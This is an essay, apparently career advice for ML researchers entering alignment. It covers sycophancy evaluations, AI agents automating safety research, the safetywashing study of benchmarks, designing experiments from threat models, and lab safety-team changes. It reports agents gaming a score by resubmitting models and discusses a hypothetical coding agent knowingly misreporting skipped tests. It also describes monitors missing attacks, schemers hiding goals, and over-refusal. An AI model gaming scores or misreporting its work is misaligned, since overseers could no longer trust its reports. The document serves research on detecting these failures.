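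Researchers can make their prompts more like real messages and measure separately whether the model recognizes a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured this when they used AI agents to find safer ways of training larger models, and they rejected any training method that made a model more aware of evaluations. This is sensible, though such a measure can miss recognition that the model doesn't show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding an evaluation from capable models is becoming infeasible. That works for a test of ability, in which the model should try its best, but it would spoil a test of sycophancy.

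Graders can share the model's errors. If both treat the same myth as true, the grader will pass an answer that agrees with a user who repeats it, and collecting more answers won't help. A grader's instructions can also favour the behaviour the grader is supposed to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into marking criteria, then used the resulting scores to train a small model. After 1,000 training steps, that model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played the values down. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result shows a risk rather than a general rule.

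A null result may only mean weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what the model can do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A researcher who tested only bare questions could conclude that a model was less sycophantic than its users would find it. ML researchers have to work as hard to make the model fail as they usually do to make their own method succeed, because a developer might release a model because of a null result.

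### Where large-scale skills matter

Older career advice emphasized engineering. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith quoted Anthropic as saying that years of writing code were the hard part and that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." 80,000 Hours advised that people who carry out research need to be very good at software engineering, while those who lead it need more research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Both guides predate the AI agents that now write much of the code.

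Debugging and fast iteration are probably the most widely useful of the large-scale skills, because every experiment needs them. Someone who can find a broken answer parser in an hour can run the corrected experiment the same day. Distributed training, which splits one training run across many processors, matters when the model is too large for a single machine. Experience with reinforcement learning infrastructure matters most for studying failures that reinforcement learning causes.

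Measuring how a model behaves, including how it reacts to a user profile, requires only prompts and responses, so API access is enough. Reading or changing a model's activations requires more than API access, but researchers can do both with a small open model, which also takes little compute to train. Chen and colleagues mostly used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and gave each training method about 30 minutes on one GPU.

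Results from small models can mislead. Of the methods Irpan and colleagues compared, DPO was the best on Gemma 2 2B, where it raised avoidance of sycophancy from 48.9% to 72.0%, but the worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A researcher with access only to the small model would have recommended the wrong method for the large one. Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. Experience with large systems is likely to be most useful for studying these failures.

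### What AI agents can do

Chen and colleagues had AI agents do almost all of the sycophancy experiment. Their study, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog, covered ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, wrote the code, trained the model and read each other's results. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

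For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, much as Irpan and colleagues had done.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, since at about $4 an hour each, five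 agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in API fees, less than one human researcher would cost for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

The study's check for side effects is an example of a weak null result. The evaluator rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general ability, but with a few hundred questions per test, it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but each method passed when judged on its own. If training had done no harm, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). The tests shared prompts and some base models, so the true odds are less extreme, but the methods probably did some harm.

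A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

Other Anthropic projects provide similar evidence. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy and other failures with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using supervision from a weaker one.

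Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on research questions with no score to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting distribution shift in models for tabular data. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in API credit to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

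The agents did all the research engineering. They debugged rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments, although Kirgis and colleagues had to fix a bug in the software that ran them. Before the study, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own, but gave them up after small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside its model, found none that worked and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both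 left more than half of their API budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they acknowledge. Weak elicitation could also explain part of the failure, since earlier runs without extended reasoning went worse, so a better setup might have helped. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, and it made most of the same mistakes. They plan to repeat the study with newer models, including Opus 5.

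### Engineering and judgement

Together these studies suggest that agents have greatly reduced the effort needed for some engineering, mainly writing and debugging code for small experiments. They provide little evidence about training runs at the scale of a frontier lab. People also still have to notice when working code has produced a meaningless number, which would be harder for a researcher who could not have built the experiment.

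Some kinds of judgement have lost value as well. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Knowing which training method to try first therefore seems less of an advantage when agents can try 150. The humans contributed the measurement. They chose the ten failures and, before accepting a benchmark, read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test drew out the intended behaviour.

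Much alignment research has no such benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents working on hard-to-supervise tasks could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. Even in Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code and judged the final audits, so a blind spot they shared could have gone unnoticed.

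For an ML researcher considering the move, knowing how to improve a score on a fixed metric matters less than it did in 2022, while deciding what to measure matters more. The two skills are hard to separate, because people often learn to distrust good results by debugging many that turned out to be wrong. A newcomer who leaves all the debugging to AI agents may never get that practice.

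## Choosing problems from threats instead of benchmarks

A researcher who wants to make language models more truthful can start from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The researcher looks up the best published score, finds a training method that beats it and writes a paper. Most people with ML training have worked this way, and conferences reward it.

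The researcher could also start from a threat model, for example that an AI agent will report safety checks it never ran. They would then find the uncertainty that matters most, perhaps whether agents do this more when nobody is likely to check, and design a test whose result would change what someone does. Depending on the result, a company might start rerunning more of its agents' work, or the researcher might drop the worry. This is slower than starting from a benchmark, and there may be no earlier score to beat.

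Much of the argument for taking the slower route goes back to a 2024 study of what safety benchmarks measure.

### The safetywashing study

"Safetywashing" means presenting work as safety progress when it mostly tracks or advances general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines which safety benchmarks make this easy. If a benchmark's score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can advertise an ordinary upgrade as a safety improvement.

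The team first needed a single measure of capability. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. With weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₂, whose squares add up to 1, a model's score is

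capability score = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*₁₂

where *B*₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, and so on. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the rankings match and −100% if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level adds little to a capability test. The team treated correlations below 40% as low.

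| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
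| Lacking weapons-related knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Higher scores in this table always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Around half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

Calibration shows how a measure can mix the two up. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better, and for whether an answer is right it splits into two parts:

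Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

At a given confidence, the expected Brier score is (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the first term had a 20.1% correlation.

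The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, and that exception matters for the rest of the study too. The high correlation for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, shows that better models answer more of them. But a sandwiching experiment like Bowman's measures how well people do with a given model's help, so the model's own score is only a starting point. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but doubt they will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is a set of questions that BBQ included only for comparison. Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric even though it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The study is therefore a stronger warning about companies comparing one model generation with the next than about researchers comparing methods on one model.

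### Replies and later studies

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary posted by four of the team, argues that safety researchers should not work on problems that better models will fix anyway. One commenter, shash42, doubted that the correlations revealed much about the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety training could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with extra safety training.

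The author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a first step towards working out which problems will persist. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores how much the scores vary. If every model scores between 70% and 72%, the most capable models could come top every time, but by too little to be worth advertising. adamk largely agreed with this too.

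A high correlation can therefore mean either that routine training is already solving the problem, which leaves a newcomer little to add, or that the benchmark misses the problem, which leaves a great deal to do. The study can't distinguish between these. MT-Bench has 80 conversation questions and a grader that imitates human preferences, so it is unlikely to detect a model that behaves badly once in 100,000 conversations. The study concedes that if such edge cases persist, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Its conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research goes well beyond what the correlations support.

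A later truthfulness benchmark suggests that the old one missed the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, and several neutral prompts ask what it believes. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts a belief it holds consistently, so how much it knows doesn't determine whether it is honest.

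Across the 27 models tested on the MASK benchmark, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute were better informed but no less likely to lie under pressure. However, a model that evades every question gets a perfect honesty score because it never lies, and MASK does not count misleading omissions.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks (48 after they dropped those with saturated or unreliable scores). They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models in different orders. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks of the same kind were frequently close to zero or negative. Results on gender and racial bias tests from the same benchmark were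 more alike than results on two different benchmarks of gender bias. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge also tended to agree with each other, whatever they were meant to measure.

The team cautions that weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. Weak agreement is still a problem for anyone who improves one bias score and claims to have reduced bias. BBQ's accuracy score behaved more like a reasoning score than like the other bias scores, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

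### The case for benchmarks

The 2024 team still wanted benchmarks, but better ones, because they trusted verbal arguments even less. For most safety areas, they listed plausible arguments on both sides. One argument against working on adversarial robustness was that a superintelligent system would never fall for a trivially altered input. An argument in favor was that attackers improve along with defenders, so the problem will persist. Among image classifiers, the correlation between robustness and capability depended on the kind of attack. It was 97.9% for resistance to naturally confusing photographs and −41.8% for resistance to small, carefully computed changes. A researcher could not have learned from either argument which kind of attack to study.

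A threat model is also a verbal argument. Someone who reasons from one plausible step to the next can spend years on a danger that doesn't exist, and nobody can show them they are wrong without a test, which a benchmark at least provides.

Benchmarks also let researchers build on each other's work. The 2024 team could compare three kinds of jailbreak because all three targeted the same 410 harmful behaviours. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the existing MASK benchmark to test a new way of making models honest, so readers don't have to judge a new test and a new method at once.

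Starting from a harm can even lead to a benchmark. Researchers built tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything looks safe. Desai and colleagues found that the results of one such test matched those of other over-refusal tests far more closely than those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, so the new tests measured a failure that the old ones had hidden.

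### A procedure for starting from a threat

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends borrowing principles from risk management, including identifying what can't be measured. Applying the same idea to a single project takes six steps.

1. Name the system and the harm. "A coding agent that tests a company's next model" is specific enough to study, and "advanced AI" is not.
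2. State the mechanism. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* distinguishes systems that strategically pursue dangerous goals from systems that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. An experiment that detects one may miss the other.
3. Ask why ordinary product work would not fix it. If customers would notice the fault and complain, a company already has a reason to deal with it.
4. Find the earliest observable sign. The full harm may need a system that doesn't exist yet, but the mechanism may already have small effects.
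5. Choose the smallest test that could change somebody's decision.
6. Write down beforehand what each result would mean. If every possible result leads to the same decision, the test isn't worth running.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* set a precedent for the first steps by giving a motivating scenario for each of 29 research directions. Capability correlations are useful in the third step, but they are only a hint because trends can reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more misconceptions, but still larger models then did better. In 2024, adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

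### From a truthfulness score to a test of misreporting

Suppose the researcher with the TruthfulQA project goes through these steps. The system is a coding agent that a company uses to test its next model overnight. In the morning it reports that all 400 tests ran and passed, but 90 crashed and it never reran them. The company then releases a model with a fault that those 90 tests would have revealed.

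Training rewards reports that look complete. Reviewers catch false claims that take a minute to check but miss those that take a day, so training punishes the first kind and rewards the second. This is the familiar gap between the reward and the intended behaviour, and Anthropic's 2025 list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, asks for better oversight where a model can learn to exploit reviewers' errors.

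Product work would probably fix some of the false claims agents make about what they did. Customers complain about code that fails when they run it, and an agent that loses track of what it has done should improve with better memory. But a skipped check produces no error message, so nobody complains when an agent deliberately reports it as done. The earliest sign of this would be that today's agents make more false claims when checking takes more effort.

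For the smallest test, the researcher gives an agent tasks that each contain a step it can't complete, such as running a test suite that always times out. In half of the tasks, the person receiving the agent's report also gets the full log. In the other half, that person gets only the report and would need a day to repeat the work. The researcher has the log in both cases, so they can easily check even the reports that the apparent reader would struggle to verify.

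MASK offers a way to separate lies from mistakes. After each task, the researcher opens a copy of the session and asks neutrally whether the tests finished. A false claim counts as knowing misreporting only if the log contradicts it and the agent answers the neutral question correctly. This would miss an agent that repeats the lie when asked, so the researcher should also read its written reasoning where possible. MASK avoids invented names such as "ABC Company" because they can make a prompt look like a test, and the researcher should avoid such cues here too.

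If the agent knowingly misreports 10% of tasks when checking is cheap and 20% when it is costly, the usual formula for 80% power gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196

so about 200 separate tasks in each condition would be enough. Before running any of them, the researcher writes down what the results would mean.

| Result | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More knowing misreports when checking is costly | Supports the mechanism | Rerun a random share of costly checks, and test changes to the reward |
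| Equally many in both conditions | The agent misreports, but the cost of checking does not explain it | Look for another cause |
| False claims that the agent believes | A problem of memory or accuracy | Leave it to product teams and retest the next model |
| None in the 200 costly tasks | A rate below about 1.5%, unless the agent recognised the test | Try more realistic tasks once, then stop |

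The 1.5% in the last row comes from the same calculation as the 1% limit for 300 trials without a failure (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Very little of the original project survives:

| | Raising a TruthfulQA score | Testing for misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed questions about misconceptions | Agent tasks with a step that fails, plus logs |
| Baseline | The best earlier method | The same agent when checking is cheap |
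| Metric | Share of correct answers | Difference in the rate of knowing false reports |
| Conclusion | The method makes answers more accurate | The agent's reports are, or are not, less reliable where checking is costly |

MASK tests what models say about known facts when a prompt pushes them to lie. Nobody asks this agent to lie, so running MASK would not answer the question. The researcher's experimental skills still apply. If the gap is real, the tasks could become a benchmark, and other people could compete to close the gap.

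### Research agendas as a source of problems

Few newcomers can invent a good threat model alone, but several developers and academics have published lists of the work they think is needed. Anthropic kept meeting AI researchers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk but did not know what developers would find useful, so it made its list by asking members of its alignment team to describe open problems.

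The list starts from decisions a developer will face, such as what to do with a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Anthropic writes that its measures of alignment are still fairly superficial, good enough for today's chatbots but not for systems in high-stakes settings that nobody can anticipate. It also says that models master capability benchmarks too quickly, and that these benchmarks often suggest more real-world impact than later appears.

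Some of Anthropic's research directions already include an open question that a project could study. For example, developers may use one AI to monitor another, and Anthropic worries that the monitor's failures will cluster in the episodes where the other AI is misbehaving. If 1% of episodes are attacks, a monitor could classify 99% of episodes correctly while missing every attack. A researcher could therefore measure the miss rate on attacks alone, including attacks by a model that has information about the monitor. The result would affect whether a company relies on the monitor.

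Anthropic would also like jailbreak benchmarks that measure whether an answer gives real help with something dangerous, instead of counting every answer that isn't a refusal. An adversarial robustness researcher has most of the skills for this. Anthropic also suggests building models of similar ability with different personas to see whether personality changes how they behave in unfamiliar situations. This might suit someone from NLP evaluation. Anthropic knew of no work at the time on automatically finding inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one does not.

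An agenda item such as "detect dishonesty" is only a direction, and the researcher still has to choose the system, the harm and the test. Items also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Anthropic asked whether monitors that read a model's activations would still work on outputs the model generates itself, and the studies of lie detectors have since answered part of that question. Anthropic's list comes with no offer of funding or supervision, and it includes directions that Anthropic wants progress on but lacks the staff to pursue.

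A developer's list also reflects the developer's position. It mostly covers how to deploy powerful systems safely, so it offers little to someone who thinks companies should not build them yet. Sam Bowman's essay "The Checklist" similarly sets out the goals that Anthropic or a company like it would need to meet as AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Lists from outside the labs are a useful comparison. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* is by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It opens with value learning and specification, meaning how a system finds out what people want. The researcher warns that the list probably favours the areas they know best. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has many more contributors, from labs, universities and governments. A problem listed by people with different employers is less likely to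 be one organisation's private concern, though the lists' writers also read each other's work.

The agendas differ partly in what they expect future systems to change. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should get better as developers use more computing power on them. In debate, for instance, two AI assistants argue over an answer, and a longer argument should leave the judge more confident. This is a sensible standard for choosing between remedies, but a small test of whether a threat is real doesn't have to meet it.

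### Three ways it goes wrong

The most common failure is probably relabeling an old project. The TruthfulQA researcher adds two paragraphs about deceptive AI to the introduction and changes nothing else. To spot this, a reader can cover the introduction and ask whether the threat affected the data, the baseline or the metric. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why it happens: people treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their work in terms that funders like. None of these requires bad faith. An old method can also be right for a new threat, so a funder should ask why the experiment fits the threat rather than insist that everything be new.

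A second failure is choosing a threat that no test result could count against. Suppose someone fears a model that behaves perfectly in every test because it is waiting until nobody can stop it. Good behaviour fits the theory, and so does bad behaviour, which would show only that the model had slipped. The problem becomes obvious at the sixth step, when the researcher has to write in every row of the table that the danger remains. They can often save the project by testing a safeguard instead, for example by training a model to hide a goal and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know the goal can find it. This tests the audit but doesn't show how likely the threat is. If even that is impossible, the work may still have value as theory. adamk and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of such reasoning, credit early conceptual work with the idea of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness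 to let people correct it. But the researcher should not present theoretical work as an experiment that only needs funding.

The third failure, a result that mainly helps capability, is harder to see because the numbers do improve. Suppose a new training method halves the coding agent's false reports, from 20% of tasks to 10%. Before training, the agent failed to finish 40% of its tasks and lied about half of those. Afterwards, it fails to finish 20% and still lies about half. The agent is better at its job but just as likely to lie when it fails. Researchers can see this by measuring false reports as a share of unfinished tasks, which stays at 50%, rather than as a share of all tasks.

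Whether such a result counts as alignment research depends partly on how one defines the field, which is disputed. Customers would certainly welcome it, but the researcher should not claim to have made the agent more honest. Where no such simple breakdown exists, the researcher can run the same test on several ordinary models of different ability. If a more capable model gets most of the improvement without the new method, the method has mostly improved capability. Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores and suggest that the creator of a new benchmark run it on some of the same models, which would take far less compute than the roughly 1,050 GPU-hours they used.

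## Moving to a safety team inside a frontier lab

An internal transfer is the shortest route into alignment for someone who already works at a frontier lab. Few people write about such transfers, since nobody outside the company expects an explanation, but Alex Irpan of Google DeepMind wrote about his.

### Alex Irpan's reasons

Irpan had worked on robotics at Google for eight years when he moved to Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024. On his blog, he ranked his reasons by spiciness, starting with the "boring" personal ones. He had been on the robotics team longer than any of his last three managers, and he wanted a change. He had thought about moving three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a competition whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took up all of his 2022, and recovering took up much of 2023.

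Irpan was also curious whether he could change fields at all, and thought he had enough of a safety net to risk failing. An acquaintance had stayed in robotics because research rewards specialists, and robotics gave him an edge over people with more general ML skills. Irpan took this argument seriously, but he expected other fields to run into the kinds of problems that roboticists already faced, so some of his experience would carry over. He had followed AI safety for a while, and he planned to choose projects that used his existing expertise while he caught up.

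Irpan's research reasons for leaving robotics were mostly about reinforcement learning, his favourite way of training agents because it is general and can exceed human ability. Robots were far from the point where exceeding human ability mattered. Most roboticists had turned to imitation learning, in which a robot learns from demonstrations, and which is easier to debug. Meanwhile, other researchers were applying reinforcement learning to language models. Irpan had always cared more about agents than about robots. He had stayed in robotics because real-world results can't be faked, whereas a method can do well on an artificial benchmark and still be useless. By 2024 he expected software agents to work before general-purpose robots did, and he wanted to switch early because rebuilding expertise takes time.

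All of this would also have justified a move to a capabilities team that builds software agents, but Irpan chose a safety team because of his concerns about alignment. Developers often train a system on an objective that differs from what they want, or fail to notice a case in which it behaves badly. They cope by inspecting examples closely and asking how far to trust their metrics. Irpan doubted that this would work for superhuman systems, or for a system that produces millions of items a second. He had once thought the best thing for alignment was to get AI products to customers in low-stakes settings, where developers could learn from mistakes. ChatGPT's release did this, and he was disappointed by how little safety research followed. He concluded that companies solve the alignment problems that block profits, and can make plenty of money while ignoring the hard ones.

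He put the chance that AI will wreck everything at about 2%. He got there by asking how likely transformative AI is by some date, and how likely it then is to develop goals, to seek power, and to succeed. An estimate of this kind is the product of the answers. With invented figures, 50% × 40% × 50% × 20% gives 2%. Raising each figure by half gives 75% × 60% × 75% × 30%, or about 10%, so two colleagues whose totals differ by a factor of five may not disagree much about any single step.

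Irpan considers a 2% risk worth working on. That is less than half the median estimate in the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, so he didn't switch because he was unusually worried. Finding work that suited him seems to have mattered more. In the early 2010s he had enjoyed the mathematics of alignment theory but doubted that it would ever matter. He had also considered fairness research, but it involved fewer agents than he wanted. By 2024 there was plenty of experimental safety work that fitted his skills.

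He warned that it "may not be a permanent move" and said he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled. In October 2025 he was still working on safety, as joint first author of the study on training models to ignore a user's wrong opinion. Irpan and colleagues used the same approach against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The method uses the model's answer to the plain request as the training target, so a harmful answer would make the model consistently unsafe. The team removed such cases from its training data.

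The study suggests that the skills that carry over may not be the ones the researcher hoped to use. Reinforcement learning was a large part of the attraction, but neither of the two main training methods uses it. Both build on earlier work, including training image models to treat a picture and its rotated copy alike, which many ML researchers would recognise.

### What a transfer offers and what it depends on

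Someone who transfers keeps their salary, knows the company's code and can ask people who already trust them for help. They also keep access to the company's models and computing power, which matters because results from small models can mislead. An outsider could have run Irpan and colleagues' experiments on small open models, but not the ones that changed Gemini's internal activations.

Knowing how the company works may be more useful now than when Irpan moved. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's main alignment team has shifted towards getting its work into production. Adding probes to Gemini to detect misuse, for instance, was complex because it touched many parts of the infrastructure. Rohin Shah, who heads the team, told Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 that implementing safety work within a frontier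 lab's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than working out what safety work to do. If he is right, an engineer who has shipped changes to Gemini has useful experience that an outsider lacks, even one who has read more safety research.

A transfer depends on the safety team having a vacancy, so even a good candidate may be turned down during a hiring freeze. Irpan moved at a good time. The team had nearly doubled in two years, growing by about 39% and then 37%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the team's 2024 update.

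The researcher's current manager and the safety team's manager also both have to agree to the move. The current manager may be harder to persuade, since their team loses an experienced person in the middle of a project. Irpan wound down his robotics projects instead of abandoning them, and a researcher could also offer a fixed handover date. A short trial project with the safety team would give its manager some evidence about the researcher and let the researcher find out whether they like the work.

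After joining, a researcher depends on the team lasting and staying interested in their topic. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activations into parts that people can understand. After getting mostly negative results on practical tasks, they moved most of their effort elsewhere. A specialist in sparse autoencoders could have lost their topic even though the team continued.

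### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI shows how quickly a lab can rearrange its safety staff. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, covers the changes in 2024 and early 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* covers events up to July 2026.

| Team | Purpose | What OpenAI did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Making smarter-than-human AI safe | Dissolved it in May 2024, the year after announcing it | Both leaders left, and others joined different teams |
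| AGI Readiness | Preparing for human-level AI | Dissolved it in October 2024 | Its leader resigned, and other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Disbanded it in early 2026, after 16 months | All seven employees moved, and its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Disputed | Its head moved to work on self-improving AI |

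OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team never received that much, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. Even a safety team with a public budget may have to compete for resources.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, describes the team as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making general AI benefit all of humanity. That isn't alignment research, so we can infer little from the team's end about OpenAI's commitment to the technical work. The Next Web, however, calls the team Superalignment's successor.

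In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years running safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) repeated the story, then corrected it. OpenAI said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but noted that the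 Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of responsibilities among senior staff.

The disagreement is partly about whether people with separate bosses for separate risks are still a team. The arrangement wasn't entirely new, since a spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. By then, two heads of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, held it for about five months.

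OpenAI mostly kept the staff of these teams. Mission Alignment's seven employees got other jobs in the company, and The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job over Preparedness. A researcher who transfers therefore risks losing their research topic more than their income. They might join an alignment team that the company dissolves a year later, and end up on a product team without deciding to leave alignment.

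Google DeepMind's team has been steadier. Shah and Seb Farquhar co-wrote its updates of 2024 and July 2026, so a researcher who joined under them in 2024 could still have had the same leaders two years later. Before asking for a transfer, a researcher can find out how long the team has existed, how many leaders it has had and what its former members do now.

### Why labs put safety staff inside research teams

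Reorganisations like OpenAI's are not necessarily a retreat from safety. Chen argued that integration brings safety work into decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and changes are hard to make. The Next Web also points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, because the staff who write the assessments aren't those closest to the models.

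Shah and Farquhar make a more detailed case for working closely with model developers. Their team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now thinks current models probably resemble the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning current models should help with aligning those systems. Choices that developers make now may also affect later systems. If progress is very fast, near-future Gemini models could do much of the research, which makes it important to align those particular models. A group called Deep Alignment therefore looks for projects likely to generalise to future systems and works with Gemini teams to get those projects into production.

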